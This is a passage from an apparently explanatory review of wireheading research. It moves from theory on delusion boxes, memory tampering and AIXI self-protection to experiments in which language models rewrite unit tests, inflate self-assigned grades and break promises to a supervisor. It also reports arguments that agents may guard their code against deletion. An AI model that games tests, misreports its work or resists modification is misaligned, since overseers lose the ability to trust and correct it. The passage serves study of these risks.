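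The theorem on realistic agents also assumes perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the theorem's conclusion fails for agents that sometimes choose the wrong action, have an inaccurate model of the world, discount the future wrongly or start with slightly wrong values. A real system would have at least one of these imperfections. In an agent with any of them, self-modification can make performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that was aligned with its designers' values can gradually become misaligned.

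### Tampering with beliefs

Hibbard's agent computes its utility from its beliefs about the world, and a physical machine has to store those beliefs somewhere. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) argue in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* that the agent may therefore have a reason to tamper with them. They imagine a cleaning robot that gets more reward the more order it believes there is. Closing its eyes wouldn't help, because it would not conclude that the mess had gone. But it could overwrite the belief stored in its memory with whichever one brings the most reward, or replace the program that updates its beliefs with one that interprets every observation as a sign of perfect order.

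Whether this objection succeeds depends on which belief the agent uses to evaluate a plan. Suppose the floor is dirty and the robot has three plans. Cleaning works 90 percent of the time, and the other two leave the floor dirty. The robot knows all this, and if it cleaned, it would see whether the floor was now clean.

| The robot's utility is 1 if | Clean the floor | Tape a photograph over the lens | Write "clean" into memory |
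|---|---|---|---|
| The picture shows a clean floor | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Its memory afterwards says that the floor is clean | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| The floor is clean, as far as its present model can predict | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A robot whose goal is for its later memory to record the floor as clean can avoid the delusion box but still deceive itself by editing its memory. A robot that judges every plan with its present model predicts that the floor will still be dirty after the edit, so it has no reason to make it. Hedonistic and realistic agents differ in a similar way, except that the difference concerns their goals rather than their beliefs.

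Hibbard's formula can be read in two ways once the agent is a physical machine. In his own framework, the utility is a mathematical function of the history, and the agent has no action that edits the calculation. Majha and colleagues give the agent such actions and reward it according to the belief it actually holds at each step. They are not sure that exact Bayesian updating prevents this kind of manipulation, even though it is a principled rule. Their doubt seems justified, because an agent that has updated correctly up to a given moment can still overwrite the result.

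In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that try to keep their future selves working toward the present objective from agents that ignore how their objective may change. The first type may have a reason to preserve its predictive model, while the second has no reason to influence it. Both results require a fixed reward function and a predictive model that affects the world only through the agent's own actions, which excludes models that other programs or people can read and respond to.

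### When the agent misrecognises the world

Even a robot that uses only its present model must be able to tell which states in that model contain a clean floor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the appeal of the design using a box that issues rewards. An agent that wants a high output from the box will try to take control of it. If the agent instead uses the box as it is now to score the expected outcome of each plan, the plan to hack the box gets a low score. The paper credits the idea to Daniel Dewey, who called such agents observation-utility maximisers, and remarks that this change makes the wireheading problem vanish after many other remedies have failed.

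They add that the problem can come back if the agent's recognition is only accurate on average. Suppose a robot's recogniser for clean floors is wrong about one state in 10,000, and the robot compares 100,000 plans that lead to different states. The recogniser will misjudge about ten of these states. If actually cleaning the floor scores 0.9 and one of the misjudged states scores 1, the robot chooses the misjudged state. A room with a photograph in front of the camera is likely to be misjudged, particularly if the recogniser learned what a clean floor is from camera pictures.

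A more capable agent makes this worse because it compares more plans. Demski and Garrabrant treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people optimise for it. The recogniser works well on ordinary plans, which involve no wireheading, but the plans with extreme scores tend to exploit its errors. Soares makes the more general point in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine acts as its designers programmed it, and the program may fit their intentions poorly. A description must therefore not only match something in the learned model, as Hibbard requires, but also match nothing else that the agent could bring about.

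A perfect recogniser would not solve the problem if the utility function refers to what people want. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that correctly identifies people and their preferences could easily satisfy those preferences by handing out the drug. The agent's observations and beliefs would be accurate, and it would really have increased what its utility function measures.

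In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) tries to close this gap. If the agent uses people's values as they develop, it has a reason to change those values. If it uses their values at a single date, which its own program moves forward as time passes, it may remove the code that moves the date. He proposes using the values that people hold just before each action, and giving the action a value of 0 if it makes people easier to please.

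To test whether an action would raise people's ratings by changing their values, the agent uses its model to simulate people rating the same events twice, once with the values they held before the action and once with those they hold later. If the events get 0.6 under the earlier values and 0.9 under the later ones, the increase of 0.3 comes from a change in the people. The strictest of Hibbard's three versions forbids such an increase at any later time, and another forbids only an increase on average.

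The test does not distinguish a drug from a music lesson, since both can make people rate the same concert more highly. Hibbard's agent uses past actions to predict which future ones will change people's values, so the protection depends on how well it generalises. He finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would never corrupt those values, and thinks designers may have to settle for an estimate of how likely it is to do so.

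## Simulations and agents that are part of their environment

Only an agent with unlimited computation can evaluate the value recursion in full. A real program has to estimate the value of its actions from a small number of possible futures. It may therefore leave a delusion box alone only because it never evaluated a future in which it used the box.

### Estimating the value of an action

Monte Carlo tree search estimates these values by sampling. The program simulates a sequence of actions and replies up to m steps ahead, adds up the rewards, and repeats this a fixed number of times. The estimated value of an action is the average total over the simulated futures that include it. In the version that *AIXIjs* uses, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, the program decides what to simulate after a history h by picking the action a with the highest

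V̂(ha) / (m(β − α)) + C · √(log T(h) / T(ha))

Here V̂ is the average so far, β and α are the highest and lowest possible rewards, T counts earlier simulations, and C is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions the search has rarely tried. In the thesis's tests, an agent that knew its environment came closer to optimal performance as it used more samples.

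The search also needs a model that can simulate the environment's replies. AIXI would use every program, while AIXIjs uses a short list. Its main model contains one candidate environment for each grid square that might hold a reward dispenser. A list of all possible mazes would be far too long, since even a 6-by-6 grid of empty squares and walls allows 2³⁶ of them, or about 70 billion.

### A tile worth 10¹⁶

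The wireheading demonstration in AIXIjs takes place in a maze with one dispenser, which gives a large reward with a fixed probability. The agent can move in four directions or stand still. It loses a little reward for moving and more for bumping into a wall. If the agent steps on a blue tile, its sensors change so that every later reward is about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely.

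In the run that the thesis describes, the agent plans six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser until the blue tile comes within six steps, then goes straight to the tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same reward. Statement 1 does not rule out this indifference, which here occurs in an agent that has no code to protect.

An agent can still miss a tile that is close enough to reach. With five actions available at each step, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible six-step sequences, and the software takes 600 samples per decision by default. As a rough estimate, if the simulated moves were purely random, those samples would have about a 4 percent chance of including the one sequence that reaches a tile six steps away at the end of a corridor. If the tile were three squares across and three down in open space, 20 sequences would reach it and the chance would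 be about 54 percent. The actual search is not purely random, but it has little to guide it towards the tile until one of its samples has arrived there. The agent also gets another chance to find the tile when it searches again at the next step.

The thesis reports a similar effect in a task without a delusion box. In a chain of states, the agent can take a reward of 4 at every step or pass it up for several steps to collect 1,000. An agent that knew the environment found the better plan only if it looked at least six steps ahead. Even then, it settled for the 4 when C was 0.01, because the search tried too few alternatives. When C was 1 or more, it found the larger reward, but not reliably. A limited planner may thus miss a delusion box for the same reasons that it misses a good way of doing its job, so designers can't limit planning to keep an agent from the box without also making it worse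 at its job.

The demonstration also doesn't test the thresholds for P(DB), because its reward is so large. Ring and Orseau's rewards never exceed 1, so their agent needs to be fairly confident that the box exists. When the box gives a reward of 10¹⁶ and doing the task honestly gives, say, 100 per step, a one in 100 trillion chance that the box exists makes the expected rewards equal.

### Four tiles

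Majha and colleagues extended AIXIjs with three more kinds of blue tile, and ran the agents on grids from 7 to 20 squares wide.

| What the tile replaces | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|
| The reward signal | Every reward is the highest possible |
| The reward function | Every state of the world maps to the highest reward |
| The observation | The agent seems to be surrounded by gold wherever it goes |
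| The observation function | Every square produces an observation of gold |

They chose the tiles using diagrams in which an arrow from one part of the system to another means the first affects the second. An agent gains by altering a part only if arrows lead from it to the agent's reward. A false picture of gold, like the photograph over the cleaning robot's lens, therefore helps the agent only if the reward depends on the picture.

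The simulated agents used all four tiles. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but those with a long enough planning horizon took it consistently. Majha and colleagues don't report how many runs they made or how often the agents succeeded, so their results don't establish how long the horizon has to be. A longer horizon may not be enough by itself. In the AIXIjs thesis, changing only the horizon made little difference to performance in the mazes, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the horizon. Twelve steps allow about 244 million action sequences, and 600 samples cover almost none of them.

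The four tiles also tempt the agent in only two ways. Replacing the reward signal and replacing the reward function both give the agent the highest reward at every step, and the two observation tiles both fill its view with gold. The tiles in each pair change different pieces of code, but an agent that judges them by the resulting rewards has no reason to prefer one tile in a pair to the other.

Majha and colleagues know of no earlier experimental test of wireheading theory except the AIXIjs demonstration, although Everitt and Hutter's 20-state simulation tested much the same choice in 2016. The shared AIXIjs software is one reason for caution, because in an unrelated experiment that used it, two agents that sought improbable observations earned more reward than the agent designed to maximise reward. The thesis leaves open whether a bug caused this.

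### Choosing the tile without having to discover it

Both papers state that the agent knows the grid's layout from the start, except for the dispenser's location. AIXIjs builds the agent's list of candidate environments by copying the grid and changing only the dispenser's location. If it does the same here, every copy contains the blue tile and its effect. Neither paper states this explicitly, but the agent's behaviour is hard to explain otherwise. The agent observes only whether the four neighbouring squares are walls, so from six steps away it could not have seen the tile or learned what the tile would do.

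The agent's equivalent of P(DB) was therefore 1 from the first step, as in Everitt and Hutter's simulation. The runs test whether an agent chooses a delusion box that its model already describes and whether a limited search finds that option, but not whether an agent would learn that such a box exists.

Testing whether an agent can discover what the blue tile does would require a model that includes the tile's effect as one possibility among others. AIXIjs has a second model, for agents that don't know the layout, which treats each square separately as empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. None of these changes the rewards on other squares, so an agent with this model could not represent the blue tile even after stepping on it. Its nearest explanation would be that every square it visited was a dispenser. Veness and colleagues used a much more general model, but the thesis rejected it because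 it would take too long to learn the mazes. A fair test is therefore difficult to design, because the model has to be general enough to represent the box and still learn fast enough to find it.

The agent also needs to visit the blue tile only once, whereas an agent using Ring and Orseau's box has to keep sending it instructions. Nothing in the maze can delete the agent's code. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether an agent with a delusion box would protect itself.

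### A definition of vulnerability

Majha and colleagues use their diagrams to define which agents are at risk. They call an agent dualistic if its actions directly affect only the state of the environment. If its actions can also affect other parts, such as the reward signal or the observation function, it is partially embedded. For an environment q, let Π_D(q) be the set of policies of the dualistic agent and Π_P(q) the set of policies of the partially embedded one. A partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

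Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q)

for every "non-simple" environment q, which is one where neither set contains all possible policies. The agent is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common in any such environment. Majha and colleagues explain that the first kind of agent may sometimes wirehead while the second always does, but they don't know how to tell the two apart reliably.

The definition concerns behaviour, so it applies to agents of any design. But it counts every use of an agent's access to its own parts as wireheading, even a useful one. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might improve its observation function in a way its designers would welcome. For example, wiping dust off its own lens could count as wireheading for a cleaning robot.

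The definition is also too narrow because of the words "for every". Suppose an agent with a six-step horizon uses a blue tile whenever one is within reach. In a maze where the only tile is 100 steps away, it behaves like a dualistic agent. If that maze is non-simple, the agent is not wirehead-vulnerable under the definition, although it would use a tile in nearly any smaller maze. It would be more informative to ask in which environments an agent's behaviour changes, and whether its designers would mind.

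### Memory that the environment can edit

In their 2011 model, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, but not the agent's record of its history or the outside computer that ran the code. They removed both protections in two 2012 papers.

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment edit the agent's record of its history but not its code. The agent can check the record by working out what it would have done at each point. A record that contains an action the agent would never have taken is false. But an environment can get past this check by cutting the record back to an earlier step, changing the last remaining observation, and letting the agent continue. The environment can repeat this for as long as the agent runs.

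A reliable clock would expose the missing steps. Even so, Orseau and Ring argue that some environments could deceive a reinforcement learner or a prediction-seeker any number of times. These agents' behaviour becomes predictable in some environments, which can then write a false history containing exactly the actions the agents would have taken. An environment could deceive a knowledge-seeker only finitely many times, they argue, because the agent's actions never become predictable. Orseau and Ring present these claims as arguments, and they admit a gap in the one about the knowledge-seeker, since they have not ruled out that an environment could turn a true history into a false but consistent one by some simple transformation of its symbols.

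Statement 1 assumes that the agent becomes confident enough about the box, which may not hold if the environment can edit the agent's memory. In the earlier example of the robot with a spare bit and a pixel, twelve matches raised the probability of a box from 0.001 to 0.8. An environment that deleted everything recorded after the fifth match would reduce this probability to 0.03. The environment could also make the robot confident about a box that doesn't exist by writing twelve invented matches into the record, as long as it could predict which bits the robot would have sent.

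Orseau and Ring also prove that in some worlds where the environment can edit the agent's memory, every deterministic agent fails. In their example, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after each of the first two steps. From then on, whenever the agent repeats its second action, the environment gives a reward of 0 and resets the memory. A deterministic agent always acts the same way in the same memory state, so it gets 0 forever. An agent that chose between two actions by tossing a coin would average 0.5 per step. For |A| actions, the paper gives an average of 1/|A|, but its rule gives 1 − 1/|A|, which is the same only when there are two actions. AIXI is deterministic, so in a world like this it would never use a delusion box that responded only to a change of action.

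An agent that allows for false memories is difficult to design because it knows neither what time it is nor what it has done before. To judge which pasts are likely, it has to work out how it would have acted in each of them, but those actions would have depended on similar judgements. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by giving equal weight to all action sequences of the same length, though they suspect that there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities. The problem also affects the survival argument, whose value recursion starts from a history that the agent can trust.

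### Thinking that takes time

In their companion paper on space-time embedding, Orseau and Ring first let the environment rewrite the agent's code and memory together, while an outside computer still runs the code. In this setting, no reinforcement learner can do as well as every other agent in every world, because for any agent there is a world that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all other agents a reward of 1.

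In the 2011 model, a working delusion box would protect the agent from such a world, because the box overwrites whatever reward the inner environment sends. But if the environment can write directly into the agent's memory, it can also overwrite the box's output. Statement 1 then requires the further assumption that the environment does not do so.

The second step removes the outside computer, so that the environment itself runs the agent's program. Let pₜ stand for the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t. The value of a sequence of these contents is

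V(p₁ … pₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(pₜ | p₁ … pₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(p₁ … pₜ) + V(p₁ … pₜ)]

where the sum runs over all possible pₜ, u is the utility function, and γₜ sets how much step t counts. The best agent is the initial program p₁ with the highest value among all programs up to a certain length. Unlike the earlier recursions, this one contains no choice of action. After the start, the environment simply computes what happens next, and Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the first program makes a genuine choice.

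The argument for using the delusion box then depends on comparing programs. If utility is the observed reward, and a program short enough to qualify can operate the box, that program may well be the best one. But working out how to operate the box now takes time. Suppose one program cleans floors and earns 0.5 per step from the start. Another spends 300 steps calculating how to use the box, earning nothing, and then earns 1 per step. After n steps the first has earned 0.5n and the second n − 300, so the second is ahead only after more than 600 steps. The infinitely fast computer assumed in 2011 would have finished the calculation before the first step. If the designers knew how the box worked, they could avoid the delay by including the instructions in the program, but then the agent would not have discovered how to use the box.

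The survival argument needs more revision, because it assumes that the world contains a clearly marked piece of code that is either intact or not. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent's utility is 1 as long as a pattern they call its heart exists. Other patterns drift in from outside and can destroy the heart, so the best initial program has to find ways to avoid them.

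This agent could rewrite everything except its heart. The survival agent of 2011, by contrast, lost all its utility if anyone replaced its code with a faster version. Statement 6 equates getting full reward with keeping the original code intact. The agent in the automaton might move away from the cells where it started, and the boundary between it and its surroundings can disappear. In such a world, somebody has to decide which pattern counts as the code, and this decision determines what a survival agent protects.

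### Why AIXI would not guard its own code

Soares has argued that AIXI cannot represent its own modification. AIXI's equations assume that it will choose its actions in the same way at every later step. It may find a machine in its environment that behaves just as it does and predict the effects of altering that machine, but it will not conclude that its own future choices would change.

In one of his examples, a robot with cargo worth $1 can trade with another agent whose cargo is worth $100. The other agent doesn't have the resources to simulate the robot, so it looks at part of the robot's memory and trades only if it finds a simple program there that is certain to hand over the $1. To get the $100, the robot has to replace its own code for a turn. A robot that runs AIXI controls only its output, so it never makes the trade, however long it trains.

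In a second example, which doesn't require anyone to read code, two agents get 2 points each if they cooperate, but one of them could gain an advantage by doing a long calculation. The other agent can measure heat, and if it detects that its partner has been calculating, it refuses to cooperate and both get 1 point. A computable version of AIXI that runs through vast numbers of programs at every step can't avoid giving off this heat, even if it intends to cooperate.

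Connecting AIXI's output to its code would let it make the trade, but the result would no longer be AIXI, and the known theorems would not automatically apply. AIXI can learn something about damage without representing itself, because its hypotheses include worlds in which its actions stop having any effect after a certain event. If someone disabled the robot for one step and then restored it, AIXI could learn to avoid whatever had disabled it, but it could not learn this from a permanent deletion.

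The objection does not affect the argument that AIXI would use the delusion box, because the agent's code stays fixed there, but it does matter for self-protection. In the earlier example with a risk of deletion, the robot raised its expected reward over 100 steps from about 63 to about 95 by guarding its code. If AIXI had not learned that deletion would make its actions ineffective, it would expect to keep reprogramming the box whatever happened to its code. It would predict a reward of 100 either way, so it would see no reason to guard itself.

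Ring and Orseau dealt with this problem in 2011 by making their agent predict what its successor would do. Soares's objection therefore doesn't refute Statement 6, which describes this modified agent and not AIXI as Hutter defined it.

The modified agent needs an accurate model of a world that contains the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent inside its world may be unable to store even one complete hypothesis about that world, and so can't reason in the usual Bayesian way. It might still have a rough model that includes a delusion box, and use the box because of that model. But the error bound behind Statement 3 no longer applies, because it requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses.

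### Treating actions as part of the world

An obvious way to model AIXI as part of its environment is to have it predict its own actions as well as its observations, as if the same laws produced both. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies this agent and calls it joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and learns only from its observations, whereas joint AIXI also gives more weight to hypotheses that correctly predicted its actions.

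This can stop it from learning even a very simple environment. Suppose the agent sends 0 or 1 at each step and receives the same number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct rewards up to the current step falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's model always assigns them at least a fixed positive probability, whatever the actions are.

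This environment is also about the simplest delusion box, since the agent receives whatever reward it asks for. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that joint AIXI would learn how the box responds. But the failure occurs on a sequence that no computer can generate. An agent that asked for a reward of 1 at every step would produce an endless series of ones, which its model would soon learn to predict. The failure therefore applies while the agent is exploring, not once it uses the box steadily.

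Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the agent scales up its probabilities by Solomonoff's normalisation, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment. The probability it gives to the correct next observation approaches 1 whatever actions it takes, provided that the environment keeps responding. This restores the learning step for a deterministic delusion box. It does not guarantee that the agent will try the actions that operate the box, and they doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance.

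Both theorems allow for the worst possible sequence of actions. Joint AIXI chooses its actions and might never choose the sequence that causes the failure, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in practice. The theorems also cover only the prediction of observations. An agent that treats its actions as products of the world could in principle predict that damage to its code would change those actions, but Wyeth and Hutter do not show that joint AIXI would predict this correctly or protect itself as a result.

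Wyeth and Hutter have doubts about Orseau and Ring's space-time model, which they think makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. They are more optimistic about reflective AIXI, a version whose hypotheses include machines as powerful as the agent itself. It can treat its own behaviour as something to learn about, without having to assume the worst about its actions. The survival argument depends on predicting a successor's choices, so reflective AIXI would be a natural agent for restating it. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter regard how it would treat self-improvement as an open question. Another version, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy and plans only one step ahead, using its estimate of how it will act later.

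## Systems trained by reward

AIXI receives its reward as part of each observation and, before every action, calculates which one will bring the most reward. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning do not make this calculation. They consist of a policy, usually a neural network, that turns a situation directly into probabilities for the available actions. A separate training program uses the reward to adjust the network, which may never receive the reward as input.

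In REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, the adjustment after action a in situation s is

θ ← θ + η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π(a | s) for the probability the network assigned to action a in situation s, r for the reward, b for a baseline such as the recent average reward, and η for the step size. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) makes the action more probable. The update therefore makes the action more likely in similar situations if the reward was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below.

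If the designers stop the training and disconnect the reward, the policy keeps acting as before, whereas AIXI would have nothing left to maximise. In their argument about the reinforcement learner, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent's utility is its latest reward. If this is false of a trained policy, the policy has no incentive to use a delusion box that raises the reward to 1. After training ends, the box would only change a number that no longer affects the policy.

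### Turner's objection

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that the premise is usually false. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button, which delivers reward, whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The argument has four premises:

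1. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. It does not by itself produce thoughts about reward.
2. While the robot is learning, the processing in its network concerns the trash in front of it, so training strengthens the recognition and collection of trash.
3. The robot does not press the button during training, so training never strengthens pressing it.
4. When the robot later understands what the button does, it judges the button by the aims it already has. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting trash, so the robot declines.

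It follows that a policy that never used a delusion box in training need not want one afterwards.

Under the fourth premise, the robot is a realistic agent, as Everitt and his co-authors use the term. The premise applies only to a robot sophisticated enough to foresee how further training would change it. A simpler robot might leave the button alone only because it had never learned to press it.

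Turner answers the common objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue genetic fitness as such. These examples show that training on reward does not guarantee a system that wants reward, but how likely such a system is depends on the second and third premises.

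Some theorems also show that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, and that policy would use the box. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions never hold in practice, because a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit and considers the case irrelevant in practice. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy without using a model of the world to plan.

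### How a trained system might still reach the box

A policy in training chooses its actions partly at random, so it may use a box by accident, and the reward then makes it more likely to do so again. How soon this affects its behavior depends on how often such accidents happen. For example, a policy might have a single parameter, the log-odds of using the box instead of cleaning. If cleaning earns 0.5, the box earns 1, the baseline stays at 0.5 and the learning rate η is 0.1, then under the REINFORCE formula cleaning leaves the parameter unchanged, while each use of the box initially multiplies the odds of using it again by about 1.05.

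| Initial probability of using the box | Average number of steps until it reaches one half |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | roughly 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | roughly 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | roughly 20 million |

The training time grows in proportion to how rare the action is. A universal agent learns about an improbable box much faster. If it gave the box prior odds of one to a million, it would need only about 20 matches between its spare bit and the pixel to consider the box as likely as not. Turner's third premise is therefore plausible for a box that takes a long, precise sequence of actions to operate, but not for one that an untrained policy would set off every hundred steps. Turner advises keeping the button away from the system until the system can model the effects of pressing it.

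A system that plans with a learned model does not need to enter the box by accident first. It can predict that the box would bring reward and choose it, much as the simulated agent in AIXIjs went straight to a tile it had never stepped on. Such a system computes reward and maximises it, so the 2011 argument applies, provided that its model predicts reward from the box. A model trained only on cleaning might instead predict reward from clean floors and give the box no value. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discussed this same uncertainty between two explanations of reward. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes a dispute on this point between Turner and the writer Gwern, who holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. Turner has limited his claim to model-free methods, so much of the remaining dispute seems to concern which methods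 future systems will use.

Even a model-free policy might come to aim at reward. Turner describes how this could happen: if a system already acts on the thought that something will be rewarding, training strengthens that thought along with the action. He also allows that varied training could favour this aim, because thoughts about reward could help with tasks that otherwise need different skills, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. He had not yet analysed language models, which learn from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. That text includes material on rewards and graders, so from the first step of reinforcement learning the model can consider what a grader wants. This weakens the second premise considerably.

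### Telling a habit from an aim

If a cleaning robot used a delusion box during training, its behaviour in new circumstances would help its designers understand why.

| What training produced | An unfamiliar box that the robot has only been told about | The familiar box, once the robot knows that it no longer raises the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of using the familiar box | Ignores it | Keeps using it until further training weakens the habit |
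| An aim of getting reward, or a planner that maximises predicted reward | Uses it | Stops using it |

A policy that aims at reward and one that aims at the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the task, so observing a system under its usual training conditions is not enough to tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a language model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set of documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

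Both copies then attempt a coding task in which they must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish only by using it. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

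They also measured whether models switched between two equivalent ways of writing a loop in Python, depending on which one the grader supposedly preferred. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points. In a version that had learned to cheat by editing the unit tests when Redwood Research trained it on coding tasks, the shift was 86 points. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 gave shifts of only 2 and 15 points.

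The late checkpoint adjusted its behaviour to preferences it had learned about only from documents, so it was not just repeating actions that training had strengthened. This supports the reply that a capable policy may come to aim at reward, or at least at the grader's approval. It does not show that the model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the model never had to choose between reward and finishing the task. In the promise-breaking case, the grader wanted the task finished. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose. Their evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and the invented documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader.

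### A model that grades itself

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave language models direct control over their reward. They first proved a simple result related to Statement 1. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that manipulating the reward always produces a reward of 1, and that no task-directed action has an expected reward above some r̂ < 1. An agent that first takes a task-directed action loses at least 1 − r̂ in expected reward at that step and cannot recover it later. Manipulation is therefore better by at least 1 − r̂. The result has no counterpart to P(DB), because it assumes that manipulation is always available and always works.

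For the experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. An external score measured performance on each task. For the summaries it was ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording with a reference summary. There were three conditions:

- In Control, the model only answered, and the external score was its reward.
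- In Honest, the model answered and then graded its own answer, but the external score was still its reward.
- In Selfgrade, the model answered and graded itself with the same prompts as in Honest, and its grade was its reward.

Africa and Ting trained with REINFORCE, using a moving average of past rewards as the baseline. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They updated only a small set of added parameters, and the updates covered both the answer and the grade.

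When Llama wrote summaries in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average self-assigned grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews in Selfgrade. In Honest, it was about 0.55 for summaries and close to zero or negative for the other two tasks. Mistral also inflated its grades in Selfgrade but, unlike Llama, still reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic.

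The comparison with Honest, the most useful part of the design, suggests that control over the reward added about 0.37 to the inflation for summaries and that the other 0.55 would have occurred without it. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence, but the scoring may be partly responsible. A good summary worded differently from the reference gets a low ROUGE score, so a model that grades it highly may be right about its quality.

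Self-grading resembles the delusion box in that one part of the model's output determines the reward, whatever the other part does. In Ring and Orseau's notation, the grade corresponds to dₜ and the answer to aᵉₜ. In both cases, getting full reward does not determine the rest of the behaviour, and Llama and Mistral did differ in how well they answered.

However, the delusion box falsifies a reward that comes from the inner environment, whereas Selfgrade had no such reward to falsify because its designers defined the grade as the reward. The models also had to give a grade in every round, so they were certain to discover the device. Nothing in the training favoured accuracy, so Llama's poor summaries don't show that it sacrificed the task for reward.

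The result is what the REINFORCE formula leads one to expect. High grades brought high rewards, so training made high grades more likely. A model that understood the arrangement and wanted reward would also have given high grades. To distinguish these explanations, one could tell a trained model that low grades now bring high reward and see whether it changed its grades before further training. Africa and Ting also caution that they tested only two fairly small models and a very simple form of manipulation.

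### Models that can rewrite their tests

In an earlier case, reported in 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had not been trained to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that this happened in fewer than one percent of trials in new environments and that further training against cheating did not eliminate it. The review treats the result as weak positive evidence because the artificial training sequence might not arise naturally.

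Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used no such preparation. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it. With five random seeds for each model, training went through the same three phases:

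- In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but with real checks that their own programs failed.
- Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded.
- After that, they replaced the tests with print statements that could not fail, and this soon dominated.

Wu and Tang describe the first phase as failed attempts to cheat. The models may instead have been imitating the code they learned from, since programmers often write tests alongside their code.

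Phi kept solving the easier problems and never went back to rewriting the tests, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models started rewriting the tests sooner.

Honest success matters so much because the training method generates a group of answers to each problem and strengthens those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose one of eight answers rewrites the tests and earns 3.5. If the other seven fail and earn 0.5 each, the average is 0.875 and training strongly favours that answer. If the other seven are correct and also earn 3.5 each, no answer is above average, so training strengthens none of them.

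A universal agent that knew about the rewrite would use it on every problem it was not certain to solve, however often it succeeded honestly, because the rewrite always earns full reward. Phi did not, which fits Turner's view that training strengthens what has worked and does not make a model pursue reward in general. But the experiment also shows that this offers little protection when a model can easily stumble on a delusion box and finds its real task hard. Wu and Tang acknowledge that withholding access to the tests is generally simpler than correcting the model.

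### A box that spoils learning

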